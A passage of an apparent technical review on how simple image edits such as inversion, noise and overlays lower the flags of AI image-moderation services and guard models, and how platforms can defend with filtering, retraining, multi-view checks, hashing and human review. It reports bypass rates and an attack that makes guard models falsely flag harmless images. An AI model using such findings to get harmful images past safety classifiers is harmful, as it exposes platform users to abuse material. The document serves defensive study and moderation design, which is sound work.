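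A provider's terms may restrict trying to bypass its safeguards or publishing benchmark results, and thousands of explicit uploads may look like abuse of the account. An auditor should get written permission where possible, without letting the provider choose the images or veto the findings.

Testers also have to decide how much to publish. People already know about ordinary edits, but a table of exact settings that work against a named service would mainly help people evade it. Stimberg and colleagues withheld their editing code because of a similar concern. Alecci and colleagues don't mention whether they warned the three providers before releasing their files. A reasonable compromise is to send the provider the settings and failed examples in advance, with a deadline, and then publish bypass rates for each kind of edit.

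Legal audit requirements leave these choices open. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and platforms above a certain size to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. It doesn't prescribe a set of edited images for testing. Because few people upload inverted pictures, a platform could report a low overall error rate even if its moderation service failed on most of them.

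## Can training or input cleaning make a moderation model robust?

A platform that finds a weakness in a commercial moderation service can't retrain the model. It can only change what it sends, by cleaning each image first or by submitting several versions of it. The provider can retrain the model, as can anyone who runs a downloadable one such as LlavaGuard. Researchers have tried both retraining and input changes, mostly on networks that identify animals or answer questions about pictures. Nobody appears to have published a test of either approach on the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon or Google.

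A defence also has to work after uploaders adapt to it. Someone whose grainy picture is blocked can try a different edit, and a test that only adds grain won't show whether that edit would get through.

### Filtering out noise

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and noise breaks that pattern. A filter restores the pattern by recalculating each pixel from the ones around it. A low-pass filter takes a weighted average, which keeps coarse shapes and removes fine detail. A median filter sorts the values in a small window and takes the middle one.

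Suppose eight of the nine pixels in a window have the value 100 and the ninth is a white speck with the value 255. Their average is 117, so a low-pass filter turns the speck into a pale smudge. The median is 100, so a median filter removes the speck completely, which is why median filters suit salt-and-pepper noise. Averaging suits Gaussian noise because it shifts every pixel's value slightly up or down at random, and these errors partly cancel.

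In the 2017 test of Google's Cloud Vision, Hosseini and colleagues cleaned their noisy pictures and resubmitted them, using a low-pass filter for Gaussian noise and a weighted average designed for specks. The noisy gazelle photograph got back all eight of its original labels, each within one percentage point of its original confidence. The service also detected faces and read a text that it had missed in the noisy versions. Its answers across all the pictures were "mostly the same" as for the originals, but the researchers give no count. They also report no results for filtered clean photographs, although a platform would have to filter those too.

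Goodman and Wei did measure how well a defence worked, though on a much easier task. They couldn't retrain the cloud services they had attacked in 2019, so they trained their own network to tell apart four ImageNet classes (cats and three kinds of fish). Their defence combined retraining on altered photographs with a median filter and conversion to greyscale. The table gives the share of edited pictures that the network classified correctly.

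| Edit | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Rotation | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Grey or single colour channel | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Blending with another picture | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Guessing among four equally common classes would score 0.25, so the undefended network did no better than guessing on blended images. The defended network did slightly better. The filter produced the gains against noise, but the improvement on rotated images came entirely from retraining.

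These figures probably overstate how well the defence works. The test set had only 200 photographs, and the researchers seem to have used the same photographs to choose the filter sizes and to report their results. They also included filtered pictures in the training set, so the network was already trained to classify them. A customer of a commercial service cannot do this. Retraining lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 99.5% to 98.5%, a difference of two pictures out of 200.

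#### What a filter removes

Goodman and Wei settled on a median filter with a window 11 pixels wide, for pictures 224 pixels wide. A straight stroke 5 pixels wide covers 55 of the window's 121 pixels, which is less than half, so the median comes from the background and the stroke disappears. If a meme 1,000 pixels wide is shrunk to 224, the 20-pixel strokes of a bold caption become about 4.5 pixels wide, and the filter would erase them. Goodman and Wei found the same trade-off in their image-quality scores, which fell as the window grew.

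A filter also edits the image, so a platform that submits only the filtered copy might let through harmful pictures that nobody had edited. A low-pass filter blurs the image, and in the July 2026 audit, Gaussian blur of at least one strength changed omni-moderation's decision on 89% of the pornographic photographs it had flagged. Converting every upload to greyscale would undo single-channel edits, but greyscale alone removed 16% of omni-moderation's flags on UnsafeBench.

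Filters also don't undo colour inversion. The median or average of a set of inverted values is the inverse of the original median or average, so a filtered negative is still a negative. A noise filter would hardly hinder uploaders who responded to it by inverting or blending their pictures.

### Restoring pictures with a neural network

Neural networks trained to restore damaged photographs keep more detail than simple filters because they have learned what edges and textures normally look like. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) used such networks to restore images before passing them to three small VLMs. The table shows scores on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, which is the paper's closest task to reading a caption. Each cell gives the score on damaged images before and after restoration.

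| Model | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Out-of-focus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 58.2 | 56.5 / 56.1 | 54.3 / 56.8 | 54.1 / 53.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 63.8 | 59.1 / 58.7 | 55.1 / 59.4 | 51.5 / 51.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 77.9 | 65.5 / 69.3 | 61.4 / 70.3 | 54.2 / 53.9 |

Restoration recovered roughly half of the performance lost to motion blur and almost none of that lost to poor focus. Denoising recovered about a third of Qwen's loss but slightly worsened both LLaVA models' performance. On a set of mathematical questions, it lowered Qwen's score from 57.5 to 50.2.

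That last result may not be reliable. On another set of questions, Qwen scored exactly 0.00 after every kind of restoration, though it had scored above 75 on the damaged pictures. A fault in the test is more likely to have caused this than the restoration. The TextVQA scores have no such anomaly, and they support the researchers' conclusion that restoration recovers only part of the loss.

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, built restoration into the model. They trained Bagel, which can both answer questions about pictures and generate them, to decide whether a picture is too damaged to judge and, if so, to generate a cleaner internal version and use it to answer. They report large gains on damaged pictures without a loss on clean ones. However, the training and the main benchmark each used 16 kinds of damage, apparently the same ones. The damage was also accidental, such as camera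 shake and compression, whereas an uploader trying to evade moderation would look for edits the model wasn't trained on.

#### Diffusion purification

Much of the recent work on cleaning inputs for VLMs uses diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. The system adds random noise to the upload to mask any hidden perturbation, and the diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. The method in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) adds noise gradually and stops once the model's features indicate that it has added enough. According to the paper, this works better than earlier defences on several models and tasks.

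The method relies on the perturbation being much weaker than the picture. Noise that shifts pixel values by about 30 easily hides a change of 4. But the overlay in the earlier example added lines with a contrast of 77 to a picture in which an arm's outline had a contrast of 70. Any noise strong enough to hide the lines would also hide the arm. The diffusion model would then have to generate new content in its place, so a moderator couldn't safely judge the original from the cleaned picture.

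Input cleaning also has practical problems. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that its diffusion model works at one fixed resolution, so the system has to shrink and enlarge each picture, which may add flaws. *CoDefend* (2025) describes earlier purification methods as having limited effect beyond simple classification, and proposes a model trained specifically to undo attacks.

### Training on edited images

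Adding edited copies to the training data is the most direct remedy, and the copies need no new labels as long as the harm is still visible. The obfuscation benchmark from Stimberg and colleagues has the most thorough experiments. The researchers began with seven general augmentation methods, which vary the training pictures without imitating any particular edit in the benchmark:

- Colour augmentation, AutoAugment and RandAugment apply ordinary changes such as shifts in colour, chosen in different ways.
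- AugMix blends several altered copies of the same picture.
- Random erasing blanks out a rectangle.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another.
- MixUp blends two different pictures over their whole area.

All seven methods improved the worst-case score of a ResNet-50, but only CutMix and MixUp helped with each of the three held-out edits. MixUp helped by far the most, and it also raised accuracy considerably on 15 of the 19 training edits. AugMix, which performs well on a standard benchmark of noise and blur, did not help with the edit that places the picture at an angle inside another scene.

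MixUp's lead makes sense, because it comes close to training on overlays. It mixes two pictures $x_a$ and $x_b$ and their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda)x_b, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_a + (1-\lambda)y_b$$

It did best of all the methods on overlays of icons, text and photographs, while CutMix did best on two of the composites.

A moderation developer shouldn't copy MixUp's label rule unchanged. If a blend is 30% a harmful picture labelled 1 and 70% a harmless one labelled 0, MixUp teaches the model to score it 0.3, and a platform with a threshold of 0.5 would publish it. The blend should be labelled 1 if a person can still recognise the harm.

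#### Training on the benchmark's own edits

When the researchers trained on the 19 edits, even small networks became very accurate on them. A vision transformer scored above 90% on every edit and above 95% on most. Accuracy on clean pictures did not fall, and it rose slightly in the ResNet-50 runs. These results are very encouraging for a provider that already knows which edits uploaders use. There seems to be little reason for an edit as familiar as colour inversion to keep removing 44% of a service's flags on pornographic photographs.

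Training on some edits did not consistently improve accuracy on others. For the vision transformer, training on all 19 edits greatly improved accuracy under the coloured pattern and the reduced contrast but not on the angled composite. Adding more edits helped only when they resembled a held-out one, and transfer between related edits could be unequal. Training on pictures pasted into a photograph raised accuracy on pictures pasted over a blurred copy of themselves by more than 30 percentage points, but the gain in the other direction was less than 10. Grids of icons were the hardest case, and a ResNet learned almost nothing about them from the other 18 edits.

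Using a larger network and more training pictures sometimes helped more than training on edited pictures. A ResNet-200 trained on all 19 training edits did clearly worse on the held-out edits than larger networks trained on more pictures but on none of the edits. Four algorithms designed to help networks handle unfamiliar data brought no significant improvement, although three of them were also given the edit applied to each training picture.

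So an uploader who knows that a service has trained its model on noise, inversion and text overlays can still look for a different edit. The search takes more effort than before, because the new edit has to fool the model and leave the picture recognisable. If the developer then adds that edit to the training set, the uploader can look for another.

Developers also have to edit harmless training pictures. If only the harmful ones have grain or inverted colours, the model can learn to treat grain itself as a sign of harm. It would then look very robust in any test that measures only how often harmful pictures get through. Fine-tuning on disguised text probably caused a milder form of this problem, as it taught a model to flag images whose words it hadn't read.

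### Training against optimised perturbations

Adversarial training, in the usual sense of the term, means training on optimised perturbations. At each step, the developer computes the faint change that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that error:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{|\delta_j| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

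The method teaches the model to ignore changes of at most $\epsilon$ to each pixel value. Stimberg and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 4 steps on the scale of 255. An overlay can change pixel values by dozens of steps, and inversion turns black into white, so neither closely resembles the training examples.

Adversarial training did not improve accuracy on any of the three held-out edits, and it lowered overall robustness to them. Training on the visible edits also gave no protection against faint perturbations. The paper's conclusion that adversarial training "does not improve obfuscation robustness" is slightly too broad. When the network had otherwise trained only on clean pictures, adversarial training significantly improved accuracy on 7 of the 19 training edits, including the icon and text overlays. A provider could get a larger gain on those seven by training on them directly.

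#### Does it pay in practice?

Two of the researchers behind the July 2026 audit had already studied this question. In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) trained 240 networks for each of three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. They compared ordinary training with nine defensive strategies, three of which used only simple edits. They tested every network against seven optimised attacks, mostly computed on a network other than the target, and six simple edits, including noise, blur, greyscale and inversion.

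They measured each defence by how much it lowered the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{mitigation} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}$$

The strongest strategy, which keeps computing new and larger perturbations as the network learns, removed up to 97% of successful attacks on the bike task. Training on a mixture of all six simple edits brought smaller but steadier gains and worked poorly against the strongest attacks. Neither strategy noticeably reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

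In 20.53% of evaluations, the defended network was more vulnerable than the undefended one. The problem is less serious than that figure suggests, because about 73% of these failures involved attacks that had succeeded less than 20% of the time to begin with, where a tiny change produces a large percentage. For example, an attack whose success rate rises from 2% to 3% counts as a mitigation of −50%. The breakdown of failures by attack also lists only the seven optimised attacks, and their shares add up to 100%. The 20.53% therefore seems to exclude the simple edits, in which case it isn't evidence that training on them backfires.

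The networks were small, old and trained for easy tasks, so the percentages won't carry over to a moderation service, though the choice between strategies probably will. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most real applications may not immediately need adversarially robust models, because current methods are costly and reduce accuracy, and other design choices can lower the risk. Moderation is a harder case for their argument than most, since people do try to get past it. But the uploaders that Stimberg and colleagues describe use photo editors, so a provider with a limited training budget should start with the edits those uploaders make.

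#### Robust encoders for VLMs

Adversarial training of a whole VLM takes a lot of compute, so recent methods retrain only the vision encoder, usually CLIP's. Developers can train the new encoder to produce nearly the same features for a perturbed picture as the old encoder produced for the clean one. The language model then receives features similar to those it was trained on and needs no retraining.

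*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) tests such an encoder in LLaVA on captioning and question answering. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) guides the retraining with detailed captions instead of the short class labels used in earlier methods. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) points out that existing methods all depend on labelled pictures from a substitute task, so it is unclear how well the robustness carries over to other tasks.

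This defence is attractive for moderation because many classifiers, including most of those in UnsafeBench, build on CLIP. But it targets faint perturbations, as did the adversarial training that failed on the held-out visible edits. A more promising variant would use the same method to train the encoder to give an inverted or grainy picture the same features as the original. That needs no harm labels, so a developer could use ordinary pictures. Whether it would work for moderation is an open question.

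### Checking several versions of one image

If a platform can't retrain the moderation service it uses, it can send the service several versions, or views, of each upload, such as the unaltered upload, a denoised copy and a negative. Some edits are reversible, so one of the views can undo them exactly. For example, the negative of an inverted picture is the original picture.

The platform then needs a rule for combining the answers. It can act when the service flags at least one view (an any-flag rule) or more than half of them (a majority vote). Majority voting works well against random errors but is a poor defense against evasion. If only one of five views undoes the edit and the service flags only that view, a majority vote misses the picture. Even if each of the five views of an edited harmful picture has an independent 40% chance of being flagged, a majority vote catches the picture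 only 32% of the time, which is worse than checking one view. The any-flag rule catches it 92% of the time.

The any-flag rule costs more in false alarms. If each of $k$ views has a false positive rate of $r$, the combined rate is at most $kr$, and if the errors are independent it is

$$1-(1-r)^k$$

If each of five views wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures, checking all five wrongly flags at most 5%, or 4.9% if the errors are independent. On a million harmless uploads, that is up to 50,000 wrongly flagged pictures instead of 10,000. The true figure is probably lower, because a beach photograph that looks like nudity in one view often will in another. It could be higher if the service flags more than 1% of harmless negatives or blurred copies, and the July 2026 audit reports no test of those. To guarantee a total of at most 1%, the platform would have to limit each view to 0.2%, and the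 stricter thresholds would miss some harmful pictures.

Checking five views also takes five requests per upload. According to Alecci and colleagues, the uploader edits a picture once with free software, while the platform pays for repeated checks, extra processing or human review on everything it receives.

The obfuscation benchmark has no multi-view test, but it provides the closest evidence on how much an any-flag rule would help. The best single model scored about 62%. When that model was paired with the best CLIP model, at least one of the two was right on 80% of pictures, which suggests that a second check is most useful when it fails on different pictures from the first. The researchers also counted an answer as correct if the right class was anywhere in a model's top five, which raised the best worst-case score to 87.6%. They warn that if the classes were policy violations, this would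 cause many more false positives, so it suits only platforms that don't mind flagging too much.

An uploader who adapts has to find an edit that gets every view of the picture past the service. If the views are fixed, a picture that passes once will keep passing. Choosing the views at random makes the outcome harder to predict, but it also makes each new upload another chance to pass. Random views are therefore of little use unless the platform limits repeated uploads or recognises them as copies.

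### Certified guarantees

The evidence for every defence so far comes from tests, and an uploader can always try an edit the tests left out. A certified guarantee is a mathematical proof that no alteration within a stated limit, including one nobody has thought of yet, can change a model's decision on a given picture.

A common method for large networks is randomised smoothing. The system classifies many copies of the picture, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and takes the most common answer. If at least a share $p$ of noisy copies receive that answer, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the decision can't change as long as the total alteration stays below

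$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the total is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.5$ is extremely heavy noise. With that $\sigma$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is about 1.16.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Making each one brighter by a single step out of 255 changes the picture by an L2 distance of 1.52, which is outside the guarantee, although nobody could see the difference. If every value lies a quarter of the range from mid-grey, inverting the picture changes it by 194, more than 160 times the limit. The decision might still hold under either edit, but the proof no longer applies. The purification paper's "provable recovery region" is a theoretical result about a method for faint perturbations, so it gives little reason to expect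 robustness to inversion or a bold overlay.

Other certificates describe alterations by their shape. PatchCleanser, which Stimberg and colleagues cite, certifies decisions against any change, however large, inside a patch of limited area that could appear anywhere in the picture. This doesn't cover a translucent pattern or a grid of icons that extends across the whole picture. A certificate also guarantees only that the decision stays the same, so if a model wrongly calls the original safe, it will also call every altered version the certificate covers safe.

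Fixed, reversible edits are an exception, because here the any-flag rule gives an exact guarantee. Let $g(x)$ be the service's score for picture $x$, let $T$ be colour inversion, and use the higher of the scores for the picture and its negative:

$$F(x) = \max\{g(x),\, g(T(x))\}$$

Inverting twice returns the original, so $F(T(x)) = \max\{g(T(x)),\, g(x)\} = F(x)$. If the service always gives the same score to the same picture, inversion alone can never turn a flag into a pass, whatever model the provider uses. The same argument covers channel swaps, with one view for each of the six channel orders, and quarter turns, with four views. It doesn't cover greyscale, which discards information that no second view can restore. The guarantee is also no longer exact if the uploader compresses the inverted picture or adds any other edit, and the platform then has to go back to testing.

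## How should a platform use a moderation service that edits can fool?

A photographic negative may fool a moderation model, but the platform can still see that the same account has had ten pictures removed this week. Alecci and colleagues recommend using commercial services as one layer of a moderation pipeline rather than as standalone filters. They did not test such a pipeline, and apparently nobody has published a test of a complete one on edited images, so the case for it rests on evidence about the separate layers.

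| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching against known images | Finds copies of pictures that someone has already judged | Misses all new pictures and some edited copies |
| Moderation model | Judges pictures that nobody has reviewed | Edits can lower its scores |
| Text extraction | Passes the words in a picture to a text moderator | Finds nothing if it can't read the words |
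| Account and upload patterns | Uses evidence that editing the picture doesn't change | Reveals little about new accounts and can implicate innocent users |
| User reports | Find pictures that passed every automatic check | Come only after people have seen the picture |
| Human review | Considers context and settles doubtful cases | Slow, expensive and often distressing |

Text extraction can also fill a gap in a service's coverage. If a platform transcribes a meme's caption and submits the words as text, OpenAI's omni-moderation can check them for hate and harassment, which it doesn't check for in images.

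An upload that passes moderation is especially suspicious if it is a near-copy of a picture that was just blocked. A platform can detect these near-copies by keeping a short-lived list of blocked pictures and comparing new uploads with it. This makes it harder for someone to keep adjusting a picture until the service returns "safe".

A second layer helps most when it catches the pictures that the first one misses. Suppose matching misses 50% of the edited copies of known images and the moderation model misses 30%. If the failures are independent, 15% of the copies get past both. The true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, and a platform can find it only by running both layers on the same edited pictures.

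### Matching copies of known images

An ordinary file hash is a short code that changes completely if a single byte of the file changes, so saving a picture again can be enough to stop it matching the original. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly. *MONET* (2026), a paper about a large image collection, describes a common perceptual hash used to remove duplicates from the collection. The software converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and describes it as a sum of wave patterns, as JPEG does. It keeps the 64 coarsest patterns and records a 1 or a 0 for each, depending on whether its amount is above or below the median.

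Comparing two pictures then means counting the bits that differ:

$$d(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\left|h_i(x)-h_i(y)\right|$$

The platform treats the pictures as copies if $d$ is no larger than a chosen limit. Compression and resizing mostly alter fine detail, which the hash discards. But mirroring reverses the sign of half the wave patterns, so about 32 of the 64 bits change, about as many as would be expected to differ between two unrelated pictures. The platform can catch mirrored copies by also storing a hash of the mirrored picture.

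In *MONET*, a limit of 2 bits grouped copies that looked identical, and a limit of 4 also grouped copies that differed slightly in resolution or colour. As the limit rose further, the hash began to match unrelated pictures with a similar layout.

#### Published tests of perceptual hashes

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, tested Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Meta's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash on 1,000 photographs. They counted a picture as having escaped if an edit changed at least 30% of its hash. No pictures escaped after compression or resizing. Depending on the hash, 44% to 94% escaped after a photo filter was applied, and 96% to 100% escaped after rotation to random angles.

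These results depend heavily on the 30% limit. With a limit of 10%, resizing let 22% to 99% of pictures escape. Whether a hash is robust to resizing depends on how loosely the platform matches pictures, and looser matching catches more unrelated ones.

In *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) ran a broader test for a different purpose, recovering a picture's history. They searched for edited copies of pictures in a list of 98,985 images from a product catalogue. Each method's threshold allowed about one false match per ten million comparisons.

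| Method | Edited copies found |
|---|---|
| PDQ | 49.5% |
| PDQ, also checking mirrored and quarter-turned versions | 54.6% |
| DINOv2-B, a general image network | 65.0% |
| Best network trained to detect copies | 75.5% |

All the methods handled compression, resizing and changes in brightness or colour almost perfectly. (*MONET* lists colour shifts among its hash's weaknesses, perhaps because it considered stronger shifts.) The methods differed much more on cropping. After a moderate crop, PDQ never ranked the right original first, while a smaller version of DINOv2 did so for 91% of pictures. When the picture was part of a larger image, the conventional hashes found nothing, while the best learned method found 58% of pictures placed on a photographic background and 18% of those inside a screenshot.

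The overall percentages give each tested edit equal weight, so they don't predict how many real reposts a platform would catch. Compressed copies are probably much more common than rotated ones. The best copy detectors were also trained on data restricted to non-commercial use, so a business may not be able to use them.

Checking mirrored and rotated versions did not reduce precision in this test, but an earlier study, *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), found that using these extra hashes effectively would require a substantial change in matching thresholds. A platform should test this on its own list.

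Learned hashing methods are neural networks, so optimised perturbations can fool them too. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) proposes a way to strengthen these methods without retraining them and tests it on eight of them.

#### Why long lists need stricter matching

If a platform compares each upload with $N$ hashes, and each comparison has a probability $p$ of a false match, the expected number of false matches per harmless upload is $Np$. With a million hashes and a $p$ of one in ten million, that is 0.1 per upload, or 100,000 in a million harmless uploads. Reducing $p$ to one in a billion would leave 1,000, but Kazempourradi and colleagues' data could not establish rates that low.

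In one test, most false matches came from near-copies, such as the same artwork on different phone cases. Memes could cause a similar problem, because a hash that tolerates small overlays may match a harmless meme to a hateful one that uses the same photograph. So a match to a meme should usually go to a reviewer, while a very close match to a confirmed abuse image can justify blocking the upload immediately.

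### Edited copies on real platforms

*An analysis of automatic image filtering on WeChat Moments* (Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata, 2018) found that WeChat checked uploads for sensitive text and for matches with a list of banned political images, and that simple edits got pictures past both checks.

The best-known case of edited copies escaping removal is the attacker's video of the Christchurch mosque attacks in March 2019. Facebook said it removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, more than 1.2 million of them at upload, so the remaining 300,000 or so had got past the upload check. Facebook later counted more than 800 visually distinct versions, including recordings made by filming a screen. It didn't say how many of the 300,000 were edited, or how many people had edited them to avoid detection.

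The evidence that people edit still images to evade moderation comes mostly from people who work on moderation. The edits in Google's obfuscation benchmark imitate ones that uploaders had used against the company's own classifiers, and SquintBench consists of images from a working moderation pipeline. These sources establish that such editing happens, but not how often.

No platform appears to publish the share of violating uploads that people have edited to avoid detection. The share is hard to measure because the system misses the successful edits. Intent is also unclear, since someone may crop a picture to evade a filter or to fit a phone screen.

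### A million uploads

To see why this unknown share matters, suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 uploads and 1% of them, or 10,000, violate its policy. Its moderation service has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it catches 9,500 of the violations and wrongly flags 9,900 of the 990,000 harmless uploads.

Now suppose that people have edited a tenth of the violating uploads, and that 30% of those the service would otherwise have caught now pass. With $V$ violating uploads, an edited share $e$, a recall $R$ and a bypass rate $b$, the number of extra misses is

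$$V\,e\,R\,b = 10{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.95 \times 0.3 = 285$$

| | Without edits | With edits |
|---|---|---|
| Violating uploads caught | 9,500 | 9,215 |
| Violating uploads missed | 500 | 785 |
| Harmless uploads flagged | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Recall | 95.0% | 92.2% |

Missed uploads rise by 57%, although recall falls by less than three percentage points. If people had edited only 1% of the violating uploads, there would be about 29 extra misses. If they had edited half, there would be 1,425. At the 44% bypass rate of inversion against Amazon's service, the original example would have 418 extra misses instead of 285.

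False flags are a larger problem for this platform than edits. Even without edits, 51% of the flagged pictures are harmless, because harmless uploads outnumber violating ones 99 to 1. If the platform removed everything the service flagged, it would delete more harmless pictures than violating ones.

### Sending doubtful images to review

A platform can avoid many of these deletions by using two thresholds. It blocks pictures that score above the higher one, publishes those below the lower one and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The right thresholds depend on how many pictures the reviewers can handle. At 30 seconds each, checking all 19,400 flagged pictures in the example would take one person about 162 hours, or 20 working days.

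A platform has reason to ask for a review when a score is near the threshold, and also when the service calls an upload safe but flags a cleaned or inverted copy, because the decision is then fragile. Heavy grain, reversed light and dark, or a pattern across the whole picture are also reasons for review, since the service may have misjudged the picture. None of these signs proves harm, because artists post negatives and old cameras produce grain.

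Suppose that 0.5% of the harmless pictures in the same million uploads, or 4,950, have unusual edits, and that the platform's software recognises every unusual edit. The service has already flagged about 50 of these harmless pictures and 665 of the 1,000 edited violating ones. Such a rule would therefore add about 4,900 harmless pictures and 335 violating ones to the review queue.

One in every 16 pictures the reviewers checked would violate the policy, so blocking these pictures automatically would be wrong 15 times out of 16. But only about one in 1,250 of all the pictures that passed violates the policy, so reviewers would find violations far more often by using the rule than by checking passed pictures at random. The extra work would take about 44 hours. Real software would miss some edits and reviewers would make mistakes, so the platform would find fewer than 335 violating pictures.

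Reviewers should see the original upload beside any cleaned version that triggered the flag, because cleaning can add or remove details. The platform must also decide whether people can see a picture while it waits for review. One compromise is to show it to the uploader's followers but keep it out of recommendations, and to treat the most serious categories more strictly.

A random sample of passed pictures can reveal failures that the rules weren't designed to catch, but it has to be large. In the example, 10,000 passed pictures would contain about eight violations, of which three or four would be edited. User reports can help find violations that the sample misses, although people in a private group that welcomes prohibited pictures are unlikely to report them.

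### Harmless images flagged as unsafe

The false alarms that Shi and colleagues induced in open moderation models could also harm ordinary users. In the scenario they presented at the KDD data-mining conference in August 2026, an attacker shares the altered photographs publicly, and image editors or chatbots then reject requests from people who use them. The researchers call this a "logical denial of service" because the computers keep running but legitimate users can't use the service.

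The method moves a harmless picture's features towards those of many unsafe pictures at once. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, using one unsafe picture caused false alarms in 38% of cases, and using 100 raised this to 85%. On two guard models, the attack also got harmless pictures labelled as a kind of violent or sexual content that the attacker had chosen, in about 77% to 81% of cases.

Lightly cleaning the images offered limited protection. A weaker version of the attack succeeded in 78.4% of cases without cleaning, 71.2% after JPEG compression, 67.0% after Gaussian blur and 61.4% after averaging neighbouring pixels. Shi and colleagues describe the changes to the images as imperceptible, but they support this with example pictures and an automatic similarity score rather than a test with viewers.

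The attack needs the model's weights and rarely transfers to other models, so it mainly concerns platforms that run an open moderation model. Before punishing anyone, such a platform could check the image with a second model that uses a different vision encoder, though an attacker with access to both models might be able to fool them together.

The study argues that false alarms erode trust and may frustrate users into switching off safety features, but it doesn't measure either effect. Ordinary mistakes can already do serious harm. In 2022, *The New York Times* reported that Google had closed the account of a father who photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's software had flagged the pictures as child abuse. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account. For a seller or performer, even a short suspension can mean lost income.

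A platform should require stronger evidence for more serious actions. One automatic flag may justify a delay or a review. A permanent ban or a report to the police needs a person's judgement and a way to appeal, except where the law requires immediate action.

### Legal duties in late 2026

#### The UK Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act requires services to have systems for dealing with illegal content. The regulator, Ofcom, issues codes of recommended measures for complying. Providers may choose other measures if they can show that these meet the same duties.

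The first codes took effect in March 2025. They call for high-risk providers to compare uploads with known child sexual abuse material, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom publishes final version of illegal harms guidance under Online Safety Act* (2024). They also call for trained and properly resourced moderation teams with performance targets.

Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 18 May added hash matching for intimate images shared without consent. It asks certain providers to use a database at least as good as the leading one, StopNCII.org. A ministerial statement of 1 June, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), allows for "demonstrably equivalent tools". In late November, Ofcom said it had spent the previous few months checking compliance and had opened two investigations.

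Several further measures are not yet in force. In Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 16 November, the regulator decided to recommend that certain providers:

- use hash matching to find terrorism content;
- extend it to more services that may carry child sexual abuse material;
- use technology that can detect abuse images nobody has identified before;
- ban users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation and abuse content.

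Parliament still has to approve these measures, which are expected to start in early 2027, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. Ofcom is also consulting until 20 January 2027 on a rule that would require providers to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report.

Ofcom also has the power to require particular services to use accredited technology against terrorism and child abuse content. Ofcom says it can't use this power until the government has approved minimum standards of accuracy and someone has then accredited the technologies. Those standards could specify how well a tool must perform on edited images. For now, Ofcom describes hash matching as finding "the same or similar versions" of an image, which doesn't specify how much editing a system must tolerate.

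#### The EU Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU law requires providers to publish a report on their moderation at least once a year, but the law doesn't impose a general duty to scan uploads. Most small companies are exempt from reporting. The report must explain what the provider uses automation for, give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate, and describe any safeguards. Platforms that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large must report every six months.

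Other articles give users some protection from automated mistakes. A platform must generally tell an uploader why it restricted a picture and whether it used automation to decide. Online platforms above the small-company limit must also offer a complaints process, and they can't decide complaints through automation alone.

Recall on the edited violating pictures is far more informative than the service's overall accuracy. In the million-upload example, edits lower that recall from 95% to 66.5%, but they lower overall accuracy only from 98.96% to 98.93%. A service that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99%.
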